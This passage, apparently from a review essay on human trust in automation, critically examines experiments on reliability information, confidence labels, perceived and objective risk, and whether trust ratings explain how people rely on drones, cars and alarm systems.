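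The students in Shaw's study knew which drone was unreliable, and this changed their ratings more than their results. Participants in Talone's study, who knew what made the robot fail, relied on it differently. One possible reason is the size of the gap in reliability. A machine that is right 70% of the time is still worth following if the operator can't do better, but reports that are wrong nine times in ten are not worth accepting.

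### Two kinds of mistake behind one figure

The kind of errors a machine makes can also change while its reliability figure stays the same. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed, with an aid that drew a box around anything suspicious. The aid had two settings and was right on 83 of 100 images in both. On the first, it flagged 6 of the 50 images without a mine and missed 11 of the 50 mines. On the second, it flagged 12 empty images and missed 5 mines. Half the participants were told which setting they had and how often to expect false alarms.

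Participants who weren't told the aid's false alarm rate reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms, while those who were told barely changed. The informed participants also trusted the aid more on average, even though they had mainly been warned about its mistakes. Hearing the false alarm rate didn't make them better at telling mines from rocks.

Knocton and colleagues regard the steadier behaviour as an improvement, and in this task it probably was. Half of the images contained a mine under either setting, so participants trying to maximise correct answers had no reason to report more mines just because the aid did. Alerts were right 87% of the time under the first setting and 79% under the second, so informed participants should have given each alert somewhat less weight under the second setting.

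That conclusion could reverse at sea, where a ship that hits a mine may sink, while a false alarm causes some delay. Navies therefore set these aids to give many false alarms. The uninformed participants, who drifted towards reporting more mines, may have been making the safer mistake. A study with a heavier penalty for missed mines could show whether informed people keep their steady habits or also start to report more mines.

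The aid also did little to help participants. They were right 81% to 82% of the time with it, compared with 84% in the later of two blocks without it, so trusting it more was not clearly an improvement.

Information can also lower trust. *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019), the final report of a US Air Force-funded project, describes a drone game in which 57 people received warnings of system failures. Half were told after each warning whether it had been true or false, and they trusted the system less than the others did. Khan and Buck think this could help prevent overreliance. But they tested both reliable and unreliable warnings, and if people lost trust in both, they would be too suspicious of the reliable ones.

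### Advice that comes with its own confidence

The most specific kind of reliability information describes a single answer. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between uninhabited vehicles with the help of a Recommender, as in the experiments on transparency. This time the Recommender was right on 75% of missions. For 67 of the students, each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The students learned in training that recommendations with the first label were right 90% of the time and those with the second 60%, and these figures were accurate.

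The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time, workload or trust. The students did respond to them, however:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |

Participants were appropriately more sceptical when the Recommender was less confident. But they were no better at telling right advice from wrong at either confidence level, and they caught fewer of the rare errors it made with high confidence.

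The lack of a benefit is less surprising given how little the confidence labels could have helped. The students chose the right vehicle on about 83% of practice missions without the Recommender. By a rough calculation from signal detection theory, an ideal decision maker with that ability, whose errors were unrelated to the Recommender's, would be right on about 86.5% of missions if she knew only that the advice was 75% reliable. With the labels, she would be right on about 88%. Even perfect use of the labels would therefore have added less than two percentage points, and an experiment of this size would probably miss a gain that small. The students scored about 84% without the labels and 85% with them.

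The lower row of the table could be a serious problem when stakes are high. The Recommender was wrong on only 5 of every 50 highly confident missions, so a student who rejected 64% of the wrong advice would accept about 2 of those 5 errors. That is acceptable if a wrong choice costs a few cents. If wrong advice could kill someone, operators would need to check highly confident answers as well, and a label that makes them less careful could do harm. But an operator with little time could use the labels to decide what to check first.

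People can also reject advice outright because the system reports low confidence in it. Tatasciore and colleagues mention a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who were shown a decision aid's confidence in its advice accepted fewer of its errors than pilots who were shown only its overall reliability. But many reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, including when it was right.

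Making automation more transparent doesn't remove the danger of telling people it is highly reliable. In an earlier experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, people were told how reliable the automation was before each block of missions. When reliability was high, a more transparent display didn't stop them from accepting wrong advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, also found that people were worse at noticing errors in a system's information when the system also gave a recommendation.

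### Risk changes which failures people worry about

None of those experiments varied the risk. Khan and Buck's project included one that did, but it measured opinions, not reliance. The researchers asked 296 people online to imagine working with a drone system as its operator or its administrator. In the high-risk version, the drone was over a battlefield and its targets might be innocent civilians. In the medium-risk version, it was looking for illegal immigrants at a border, and in the low-risk version, it was looking for whales on behalf of a company.

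Everyone received the same four facts about the system and rated from 1 to 7 how much each would affect their thinking about the decision.

| Fact about the drone system | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication errors are highly probable | 5.46 | 5.42 | 4.76 |
| Response is occasionally slow | 5.06 | 4.40 | 4.16 |
| Hardware failures are improbable | 3.72 | 3.13 | 2.98 |

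Ratings for the remaining fact, that a recent software update had fixed some bugs, didn't vary significantly with risk. People seem to give more weight to news of failures, but not of repairs, when more is at stake. If this carried over to behaviour, information about where a robot fails would affect people more on dangerous missions. Talone's abstract doesn't report such an interaction.

There are reasons to doubt that it would carry over. The questions changed along with the risk. People in the battlefield version rated whether slow response would make them think about innocent civilians among the targets, while others rated whether it would make them think about something more trivial. A question about civilians may get higher ratings whatever people think of the drone. The researchers also suggest that some people in the whale version felt a good deal of risk, because they might lose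 their job if they failed at their only task. Finally, people who think more about a failure won't necessarily check for it.

### How much a missing interaction can show

Very few experiments combine risk with reliability information. *No Risk No Trust* varied both, but measured how risky people felt it was to depend on the car. Antifakos and colleagues (2005) showed people how confident a system was in tasks of low, medium and high importance. Khan and Buck report that the display helped people predict the system's behaviour and improved their trust, but don't mention whether it helped more when the task was important. Loft and colleagues combined risk with transparency, and Satterfield combined it with experience of the automation, which is another way to learn when a machine fails. Of these, only Talone tested whether reliability information made reliance more appropriate at two levels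 of risk.

That makes the sample size important. Suppose Talone had 80 participants, with 20 in each group. The standard error of the interaction between risk and information would be

√(4 × SD²/20) ≈ 0.45 SD,

where SD is the standard deviation of people's scores. The 95% confidence interval would then extend about 0.9 SD in either direction. If the information had the same measured benefit at both levels of risk, its true benefit could still be 0.9 SD larger at high risk, or 0.9 SD smaller. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.8 SD is already a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.5 SD, an experimenter would need about 125 people in each group, or 500 in total.

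Risk could also have no effect on average and still change how much reliability information helps. If high risk made uninformed people choose worse and informed people choose better by the same amount, the two changes would cancel out in the average, but the information would help more at high risk.

The share of the robot's reports that each of Talone's four groups accepted in the good environments and in the poor ones would show whether danger made people warier of the robot everywhere or helped the informed groups use what they knew about it.

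## Why do trust ratings and behaviour respond differently to risk?

Higher risk sometimes changes how people use automation without changing how much they say they trust it. This happened in Lyons and Stokes's convoy task, whereas in Ebinger's driving simulator trust ratings and use of the automation fell together. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI systems. In one, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk instead lowered people's stated trust in AI advice, relative to human advice, more than it changed how much they relied on the AI.

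We should expect some mismatch between trust ratings and behaviour even from a sensible person. The soldier in the earlier example believes the robot is right 90% of the time, and checking its reports is worthwhile once the stakes exceed 12.5. She should therefore accept a report at stakes of 10 and check it at stakes of 100. If a questionnaire asks her how good the robot is, she should give the same answer in both cases, because her opinion of it hasn't changed.

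Two other findings are harder to explain. In an experiment with alarms, trust helped explain people's behaviour only when they had something to lose. In another experiment, a threat unrelated to the machine's quality seemed to make busy people trust it more.

### Does trust carry the effect of the machine's errors?

Many researchers assume that a machine's errors lower people's trust, and that lower trust then changes their behaviour. They call trust a mediator because it links the errors to the behaviour. Suppose that a robot starts to give more false alarms, and soldiers respond to 60% of its buzzes instead of 90%. The false alarms also lower the soldiers' trust by 2 points on a questionnaire. Among soldiers who have heard the same number of false alarms, the response rate is 6 percentage points lower for those who trust the robot one point less. The loss of trust then accounts for 2 ×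 6 = 12 of the 30 percentage points, which statisticians call the indirect effect. The other 18 have some other cause, perhaps that soldiers remember how many buzzes were false. If soldiers who had heard the same number of false alarms behaved the same whatever their trust, the indirect effect would be zero, even though trust and the response rate had both fallen.

Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested whether trust plays this part. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to an alarm system. Everyone used one system that was right 90% of the time and another that was right 60% of the time. The errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. Half the participants, the high-risk group, faced a longer session if they performed badly.

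The researchers proposed that trust can affect behaviour only if something is at risk and the operator has an obvious choice about whether to depend on the system. An alarm presents that choice because the operator has to act on it or ignore it. When no alarm sounds, she can keep flying without noticing that she is depending on the system. They therefore expected trust to explain how people respond to false alarms (compliance, in Meyer's terms) but not how they respond to misses (reliance).

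Overall, as expected, more false alarms lowered compliance but did not change reliance, while more misses lowered reliance but did not change compliance. Trust accounted for part of the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured trust playing no part in the effect of misses on reliance.

Chancey and colleagues also asked about three grounds for trust proposed by Lee and See: what the system does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). Only in the high-risk group did false alarms affect compliance through purpose-based trust and reliance through process-based trust. Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), adds that these effects ran through the grounds in sequence, starting with performance. Participants seem to have first noticed that the system was performing badly, then thought less of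 how it worked and what it was for.

This is the best evidence that trust matters more for behaviour when something is at stake, but I would not lean on it heavily.

Each risk group had only 44 people, and a link that is statistically significant in one group but not in the other may still be about equally strong in both. Three grounds for trust, two types of error and two types of behaviour also give 12 possible chains in each group, so one could appear by chance. The theory doesn't explain why purpose should matter for alarms and process for silence.

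The researchers also measured trust without manipulating it. A participant who noticed every false alarm would probably give low trust ratings and ignore more alarms, even if the trust she reported did not influence her choices. The threat of a longer session may have made people pay closer attention to the alarms. Their ratings and behaviour would then both have followed the errors more closely, and trust would have looked like a mediator.

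### Experiments without a threat

Earlier experiments had found much weaker links between trust and behaviour. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response Behaviors*, gave 44 people a similar flying task and alarm system. They measured trust halfway through the session, before the behaviour it was meant to explain. Trust explained part of the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system. It didn't explain how quickly they responded, or why they responded differently to systems prone to false alarms and systems prone to misses. Bustamante (2009) used structural equation models, which estimate several such links at once, and found little evidence that trust was a mediator.

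Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, found none. Their 56 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an automatic system inspected a container about every eight seconds. A red light signalled that the contents were faulty, and participants decided whether to click "repair" without being able to check the alarm. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, and participants learned their group's percentage from 100 practice containers with feedback.

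People responded to over 90% of alarms when 70% or more were true, and to far fewer when most were false. Their trust ratings, however, were lowest when half the alarms were true, and somewhat higher when almost all were false. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings reflected how predictable the alarms were. That makes sense, since someone who knows that nine alarms in ten are false can ignore them with confidence.

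The reported correlations show how little of the effect went through trust. Perceived reliability correlated 0.65 with the response rate and 0.30 with trust, and trust correlated 0.35 with the response rate. The link between trust and responses, for people who perceived the same reliability, is

(0.35 − 0.65 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.17.

The indirect effect is therefore about 0.30 × 0.17 = 0.05, out of a total effect of 0.65. This method assumes straight-line relationships, so it may understate the role of trust when trust falls and then rises.

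Wiczorek and Manzey conclude that people considered which strategy was most efficient instead of relying on their trust. Participants' choices support this only partly. A correct decision about a container earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2, so participants should have responded to every alarm when more than half were true and to none when fewer were. They came close to this with the better systems. With the worse ones, they responded to roughly the share of alarms they believed to be true, which is less efficient. If 30% of alarms are true, ignoring them all earns an average of 0.8 points per alarm, while responding to a random 30% earns only 0.32.

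Trust may not have mattered here because practice had left participants with little uncertainty about the alarms. Lee and See's definition of trust requires uncertainty as well as vulnerability, and someone who already knows the odds can act on them directly. A lack of stakes seems a less likely explanation, since participants could earn a bonus of up to €8 on top of a basic €7, and they took home €13.10 on average. Losing that bonus seems at least as serious as the threat of a longer session.

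### A threat that raised trust

In *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (2019), Sato, Yamani and colleagues had 40 participants use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching four engine gauges. A warning light helped with the gauges, and 14 of its 20 warnings in each 20-minute block were true. The researchers borrowed a threat from Chancey, telling half the participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly, but never enforced it. Everyone did one block with easy tracking and one with tracking that needed more frequent corrections.

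The threat worked as a manipulation of perceived risk. On a scale from 5 to 60, the threatened group averaged 44.4 and the others 30.0, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. Its effect on trust was much less clear. These are the average scores for performance-based trust:

| | Easy tracking | Hard tracking |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Threat of repeating the experiment | 45.2 | 48.5 |

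Harder tracking went with lower trust when there was no threat and with higher trust when there was one. The data were 4.6 times as likely under a model with this interaction as under one without it, which is moderate evidence for it. Neither change was convincing on its own, and the threat had no clear effect across both blocks. Process-based trust followed the same pattern more weakly, and purpose-based trust showed no clear effects.

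One proposed explanation for mismatches between trust and behaviour is that busy people have to depend on a machine whatever they think of it. That would raise reliance and leave ratings unchanged. Sato and colleagues instead found that ratings changed, but they detected no effect of the threat on where people looked, how fast they responded or how many mistakes they made. Participants also rated the hard block as about as demanding as the easy one (51.7 against 49.8 on a scale from 6 to 126), so it may not have overloaded anyone.

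People who need a machine and would suffer if it failed may persuade themselves that it is good. This would fit the threatened group's scores, but Sato and colleagues didn't test it.

The lack of change in behaviour is weak evidence too. Most of the comparisons were inconclusive, which is common with 19 people in each group after exclusions. The task also gave participants little chance to act on their trust, because they had instructions for responding to both true and false warnings and could see the gauges for themselves. Speed and accuracy in such a task depend at least as much on skill and attention as on trust.

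### Ratings of the machine, decisions about a case

Even when researchers don't vary risk, trust ratings leave most of the variation in people's behaviour unexplained. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, trust and compliance with automated advice correlated at 0.45, so trust accounted for about 20% of the variation in compliance. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, trust during training correlated at 0.31 with later reliance on a system's all-clear signals, but did not correlate reliably with compliance with its alarms. The second result fits poorly with Chancey's theory, which links trust to compliance with alarms.

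Trust ratings and behaviour may respond differently partly because people rate the machine in general but make decisions about one case at a time. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked people online whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, which were mixed in a ratio of 51 to 49. Participants answered, saw an automated recommendation and could then change their answer. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The researchers asked about trust every ten images. They analysed only 80 of the 139 people they recruited, because the others did so poorly on their first answers that they probably weren't engaged.

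Trust didn't differ between the groups at any stage. Dependence, measured as how often people switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with theirs, rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 images in the group whose aid improved and fell by about 3 in the other group. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, though neither trend was significant on its own. From the first block to the last, dependence changed by 10 to 15 points, while the aid's reliability changed by 50 points.

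People could produce this trend without learning anything about the aid. Suppose a participant's first answer is right 70% of the time. If the aid is right only half the time, she is right in 70% of their disagreements. If the aid is perfect, she is wrong in all of them. Suppose she also feels less sure on the images she gets wrong, so when they disagree she switches to the aid's answer on 45% of those images and 30% of the others. Her dependence will then be about 35% with the poor aid and 45% with the perfect one, even if her opinion of the aid stays the same.

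The same reasoning applies to risk, because someone who decides case by case can respond to how sure she is and how much she could lose without either affecting her rating of the machine. Holland and colleagues' experiment supports this account of ratings, but they didn't vary the stakes and offered only a small bonus, so it doesn't test whether danger widens the gap between ratings and behaviour.

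### Which risk belongs in a model of trust?

Stuck and Tomlinson argue that models of trust have treated risk too vaguely. Their model separates situational risk, which they link to how people behave towards automation, from relational risk, which they link to how much people trust it.

This explains several of the mismatches. The virtual heights in Hoesterey and Onnasch's experiment raised only situational risk, and people's ratings of the aid didn't match their checking. Ebinger's swerving car raised both kinds of risk, and both measures changed. Sato's result fits less well, because the threat of having to repeat the experiment is a situational risk, yet it seemed to change trust when the tracking was hard.

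The link between relational risk and trust is also less informative than it seems. "How risky is it to depend on this machine?" and "How far do you trust this machine?" are nearly the same question with the scale reversed, so a strong negative correlation is almost guaranteed. Situational risk avoids this problem because an operator can consider a mission deadly and still rate the robot highly.

Stuck and Tomlinson also add risk-taking propensity, a person's general willingness to take risks. Two soldiers may agree that the robot is right 90% of the time and that the building is dangerous, yet one may check every room while the other checks none. If such differences are large, they weaken the correlation between trust and behaviour in any experiment that doesn't measure them. They could also matter more at high stakes, where cautious and bold people have more reason to act differently. Danger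 might then weaken the link between trust and behaviour, although Chancey and colleagues found that it strengthened the link.

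## How closely does perceived risk follow objective risk?

Two soldiers may differ in boldness and also in how dangerous they think a building is, and both may be wrong about the danger. A soldier can misjudge the harm, for instance if she doesn't know how far the blast from a missed device would reach, or misjudge how often the robot misses one. She can also judge both correctly on her first day and feel much calmer by her fiftieth, though the buildings are no safer.

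### When a car cuts in

People seem to judge risk best when they can watch the danger develop. He and colleagues tested this in their driving simulator, with the automation driving at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane. A car merged 5, 15 or 25 metres ahead. The car in front of it then braked gently, firmly or hard (2, 5 or 8 m/s²). A tenth event had hard braking without a merge. Each driver went through all ten events twice, in random order, and rated the danger after each one.

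The researchers then fitted a formula to the ratings, which ran from 0 to 10:

rating = 9.38 − 2.47 × ln(smallest gap in metres) + 0.20 × braking − 0.04 × years of driving + 0.47 × gender.

Halving the smallest gap added about 1.7 points to the rating (2.47 × ln 2), and braking at 8 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² added 1.2 points. Drivers with 20 more years of experience gave ratings about 0.8 points lower, and women gave slightly higher ratings than men.

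The formula's predictions correlated 0.98 with the drivers' average ratings but 0.73 with individual drivers' ratings, where the typical error was 1.8 points. Two drivers who watched the same event could easily disagree by two or three points. An experimenter who knows that a "high risk" condition felt riskier on average therefore still doesn't know whether it felt risky to a particular participant.

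Gap and braking measure how critical an event is, which is not quite the same as the chance of an accident. He and colleagues designed the drive so that no accidents would happen, but three drivers nearly hit the car ahead. The researchers left those drivers out of the formula, so it describes the milder events better than the worst ones, where a misjudgement would matter most.

*A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023) presents a later formula, based on how much a driver would have to brake and steer to avoid a collision. The formula also accounts for the unpredictable behaviour of nearby cars, imprecise control of the driver's own car, and the severity of a collision. It generally predicted people's risk ratings better than three other models on two datasets, which makes sense if drivers judge risk partly by how hard it would be to avoid a collision.

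### Hazards that drivers don't notice

On a real road, perceived risk follows objective risk less closely. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla around Delft and Rotterdam, partly by hand and partly with Level 2 automation, in which the car helps with both speed and steering while the driver supervises. As in He's simulator, the drivers reported risk by squeezing a pressure sensor, this time with the right thumb.

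Drivers reported no less risk with the support than without it, even though the car followed others too closely less often. Gaps of under 0.8 seconds (about 22 metres at 100 km/h) fell from 80.6 to 11.4 per hour on quiet highways and from 66.3 to 42.2 on busy ones. Drivers also reported about the same risk on every type of road, although cars merged in front of them about 13 times more per hour on the busy highway than on the quiet one.

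Stapel and colleagues conclude that drivers notice the obvious hazard of an approaching collision but miss the hidden hazard of a short gap. The sensor data only weakly support this conclusion. Drivers signalled risk in 3.2% of the short gaps and in 5.3% of the moments when they were less than three seconds from a collision at their current speeds. Neither rate suggests much alarm. Skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, is better evidence for the distinction because it responded strongly to impending collisions and not at all to short gaps.

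The drivers' sensor reports were also unreliable. Half the drivers occasionally forgot to squeeze the sensor, half occasionally squeezed it late, and only eight had no difficulty. The device had worked in the simulator, where people only had to watch the automation drive. Spoken ratings, which an experimenter asked for every 40 seconds, did vary with the road. Trust in the situation was 84.9% on the quiet highway and 82.1% on the busy one. The drivers apparently noticed some difference, so the flat sensor readings are poor evidence that they felt none.

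Body signals didn't reliably identify risky moments either. The researchers trained a neural network to detect them from skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size. It labelled 59% of the risky events as risky, but also 36% of the uneventful moments.

Counts of dangerous events can mislead too. On the winding road, hard braking rose from 44.3 to 68.6 times per hour with the support on, because drivers braked to switch it off before roundabouts. A researcher who took each hard brake as a sign of danger would conclude that the support had made the road more dangerous. Crashes are too rare to count in an hour's drive, so driving researchers need a substitute for objective risk, but every substitute counts some harmless events and misses some dangerous ones.

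### Failures that people never see

A soldier can learn how often her robot fails only from the failures she hears about or sees. If it fails in a share p of cases, independently each time, the chance that she sees no failure in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a machine has a 1% chance of failing on each trial, the chance that it makes no errors in 50 trials is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, so about 60% of people who use it for 50 trials will never see it fail. A person would need about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

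Suppose people take the record they have seen as the machine's failure rate. Then the 60% who have seen no failures believe it never fails. The other 40% have seen at least one failure in 50, so they believe it fails at least 2% of the time, which is at least double the true rate of 1%. The average belief is exactly right because the overestimates balance the underestimates, even though no individual's belief is right.

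This affects whether people check the machine's work. In the earlier example, a check cost 1 and caught 80% of errors, so checking a machine with a 1% failure rate is worthwhile when the stakes are above 125. At stakes of 200, everyone should check, but the 60% who have seen no failure see no reason to. At stakes of 100, nobody should check, but the 40% who have seen a failure think they should. A researcher would record overreliance at stakes of 200 and underreliance at stakes of 100, even though the people and the machine are the same.

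People underestimate rare failures after a clean record when they assume that a system they haven't seen fail doesn't fail. A more careful person could use the rule of succession from the virtual-height example, which still gives an estimated failure chance of 1/52, or 1.9%, after 50 successes in a row.

People who do see a failure probably react strongly. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), failures changed people's trust more than successes did. But the reaction may not last. *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) found that malfunctions and requests to take over lowered drivers' trust in an automated car, but that trust recovered as the car kept driving without errors. Clear information before the drive about what the system could and couldn't do prevented this loss of trust.

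### A model of how people remember a machine

Memory could produce both the jump and the recovery. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) simulate a person who learns how reliable a machine is using only ordinary memory. The simulated person stores each experience as a set of clues, a choice and an outcome. Before each new choice, she recalls similar experiences and blends their outcomes into an expectation.

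How easily she recalls an experience depends on its activation:

activation = ln(Σ t^(−0.5)) + noise.

Here t is the time since each occasion she had that experience, and the sum runs over all the occasions. Frequent and recent experiences are easier to recall, and those that resemble the current situation also get more weight.

Without the noise and the similarity, fading gives each of 50 trials a weight of t^(−0.5), where t is how many trials ago it happened. The weights add up to about 12.75. If the machine's only failure was on the last trial, its weight is 1, and the estimated failure rate is 1/12.75, or 7.8%. If the failure was 49 trials ago, its weight is 1/7, and the estimate is 1.1%. The machine failed once in 50 trials, or 2%, in both cases, but the estimate is about seven times as high just after the failure as it is much later.

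Lebiere and colleagues compared the model with data from people searching aerial images for a target. Before each search, people chose help from either an automated aid, which pointed to a location immediately but was right only 70% of the time, or a human "commander", who was always right but took five seconds. Clues such as the age of the data indicated when the aid was likely to be wrong. On average, people rated the aid's reliability at 74% to 82%, depending on which clues they saw, and the model's estimates were 77% to 81%.

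Both are too high, but perhaps for a good reason. In the baseline simulations, the automation was right 77% to 82% of the time when the simulated person chose it, since she tended to avoid it when the clues were bad. Someone who chooses well when to use a machine sees it perform better than it does overall. If she rates the performance she has seen, her answer may be accurate, though it would be a poor guide to how the machine would do if she used it everywhere. The same could happen with danger, because a soldier who takes over whenever a building looks dangerous will see the robot work mostly in the safe ones.

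The timing of failures also mattered. In some simulations, the researchers added failures that lowered the automation's reliability from 70% to about 63%. The simulated person chose the commander more often when these failures were concentrated in the first third of the 143 searches than when the same number were spread evenly. With only one kind of clue on the screen, the share rose from 40% to 49%. But at the end, the simulated person still rated the automation's reliability at 81% to 83%, because the early failures had faded from memory. The researchers tested these disruptions only on the model, so an experiment would be needed to show whether people forget as quickly.

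### Is the machine riskier than doing it yourself?

Even someone who knows exactly how often a machine fails needs to compare it with her own performance. One driving simulator experiment offers a measure for this, called relative risk, which borrows its name from epidemiology. Sixteen people followed a lead car for about 12 minutes at a time. They started with 500 points and lost 2 for each lapse in lane position or distance, 50 for hitting a vehicle and 100 for hitting a pedestrian. They could switch the automation on and off as they liked. The measure is

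relative risk = points lost with automation on / (points lost with automation off + 1).

The 1 avoids dividing by zero. Points lost reflect both how often things go wrong and how badly, so they are a reasonable stand-in for objective risk. The experimenters read a value above 1 as a reason to drive by hand.

This reading is wrong unless drivers use the automation about half the time. Suppose a driver loses 30 points in 9 minutes with the automation on and 20 points in 3 minutes with it off. Her relative risk is 30/21 ≈ 1.4, so on this reading she should switch the automation off. But she lost 3.3 points a minute with it and 6.7 without it, so it halved her rate of loss. Epidemiologists avoid this error by dividing the number of cases in each group by the number of people in it. The equivalent here is to divide the points lost in each mode by the minutes spent in it.

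The experiment's results show the problem. After about four minutes, the average relative risk was higher with good automation than with poor automation. That would be bizarre if the measure captured risk, but it is what we should expect if people keep good automation switched on for longer, as these drivers did:

| Automation | Share of the drive with automation on | Raw ratio if automation and driver lose points at the same rate |
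|---|---|---|
| Good cruise control | 77% | 3.3 |
| Good cruise control and lane keeping | 68% | 2.1 |
| Poor cruise control | 43% | 0.8 |
| Poor cruise control and lane keeping | 32% | 0.5 |

Average scores are a better benchmark. For most of the drive, the drivers scored better with three of the four systems than when they drove entirely by hand. The exception was the poor full automation, which they also used least. But they used the poor cruise control less than the good full automation (43% against 68%), even though they scored better with the cruise control. They may have judged the automation by its visible mistakes and given too little weight to their overall performance. The manual drive was a practice lap that always came first and didn't count towards their pay, so it probably understates how well they could drive by hand.

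The drivers quickly learned which systems were unreliable, though nobody had told them. For the first 50 seconds they used the poor versions slightly more than the good ones, and after that they used the poor versions steadily less. These systems made frequent, visible mistakes, so they were far easier to judge than a machine that fails once in a hundred trials. Even so, the two lowest scorers kept the poor full automation on for 55% of the drive. The three highest scorers kept it on for 19%, but five people are too few to support a claim about skill.

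The experimenters didn't ask how risky the automation felt, so drivers' perceptions have to be inferred from when they switched it on. Drivers could also choose when to use it. If they used it on easy stretches and drove the hard ones themselves, the automation would look safer than it is, even when risk is calculated per minute of use.

### Getting used to danger

People's fear can also fade while the danger stays the same, as it did at Hoesterey and Onnasch's virtual height of 70 metres.

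He and colleagues looked for something similar by repeating each event. They report that drivers perceived less risk the second time, but repetition was not retained in their formula for perceived risk. It was retained in their formula for trust, and trust was about 0.4 points higher on the second exposure. The drivers may have concluded that the automation could handle these events, rather than become used to them.

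Feeling calmer about a machine is sometimes justified. A person who overestimated the danger should feel calmer once the machine's good record shows her that it rarely fails, but the same record gives no reason for calm to someone who already knew the failure rate. Virtual reality experiments are harder to interpret because the participant is standing on a laboratory floor. If her fear fades because she has learned that she can't really fall, her perceived risk has moved closer to the risk she actually faces and further from the simulated risk.

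The effect of driving experience in He's formula is ambiguous in the same way. More experienced drivers may have grown used to close merges. They may also be right to feel safer, if they are quicker to brake when the automation doesn't.

Chancey and colleagues studied these questions in *Human-Automation Trust Development as a Function of Automation Exposure, Familiarity, and Perceived Risk* (2024), using a high-fidelity simulation of remotely operated aircraft. The three factors are hard to separate because every safe flight adds to exposure and familiarity and probably lowers perceived risk. An experimenter could separate them by raising the danger for operators who already know the automation well. If those operators respond like newcomers, familiarity hasn't dulled their sense of the danger.

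### Who is in control

Automation may also change how people treat a risk by changing how much they feel in control of it. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, ran three experiments with a task in which people inflate a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns a little money, but the balloon bursts at a random point, and the player then loses the money earned from that balloon. Psychologists measure risk-taking by the number of pumps on balloons that didn't burst.

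In the first experiment, 55 students either pressed a key for each pump or started the inflation and let the computer continue until they stopped it. They stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps when they pumped themselves and 14.8 when the computer pumped. Automation made them more cautious even though the risk was the same.

It didn't make them wiser. If the bursting point was equally likely to be any pump from the 2nd to the 45th, stopping after k pumps earns

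k × (45 − k)/44

on average, in units of one pump. This is highest at 22 or 23 pumps. The students were probably too cautious already, and automation seems to have moved them further from the best policy. The size of the gap is uncertain, because counting only unburst balloons leaves out many of the boldest attempts.

The second experiment varied only how much say 43 students had in starting the inflation. The computer did all the pumping. In the most automated version it also started by itself at a random time, and in the least automated one the student chose when to start and which key to press. After each balloon, students rated how much in control they had felt, from 1 to 7. The average rating rose from 3.8 in the most automated version to 5.1 in the least. The average number of pumps rose from 20.5 in the most automated version to 21.7 in the one where students chose the time but not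 the key. The difference is small, but it is striking that there was one, since who started the inflation did not affect when the balloon would burst.

Chen and Zhang conclude that automation reduces risk-taking by reducing the sense of control, but the risk-taking may instead have affected the sense of control. Students rated their control after they knew whether the balloon had burst, and the analysis covered only balloons that hadn't. Pumping a balloon a long way without bursting it may well make someone feel more in control.

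In the third experiment, 51 students sometimes got a warning when a balloon reached 45% to 55% of its capacity. The warning appeared on 80%, 50% or 20% of balloons, and the screen showed students the rate. They pumped 37.4 times with the most reliable warnings and 32.5 times with the least. Chen and Zhang call this greater risk-taking, but students could also use a warning to work out how far they could safely pump. A student warned at pump 20, for example, could have known that the balloon would hold at least 36 pumps and gone on to 35 at no risk. The number of burst balloons didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, which suggests that students used better information to pump further without taking more risk.

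Chen and Zhang didn't ask participants how dangerous the task felt, so their results show how people act on a risk rather than how they perceive it. The results still complicate comparisons between automated and manual work, because people may behave more cautiously at the same odds when a machine acts for them, and an experimenter could mistake this caution for distrust of the machine.

### How experiments create danger

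Ethics committees won't let researchers endanger volunteers, so experimenters use milder substitutes for danger. These substitutes differ in what participants can actually lose and in how well researchers have checked that participants felt at risk.

| Source of risk | Example | What the participant could really lose | Evidence that it felt riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story | Khan and Buck's drone over a battlefield or over whales | Nothing | Doubtful, since some people may have feared for their imaginary job in the low-risk version |
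| A longer or repeated session | Sato and colleagues | Time | Ratings 1.4 standard deviations higher |
| Money | Johnson | Part of a £1.50 or £4.50 bonus, as far as participants knew | None, since both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5 |
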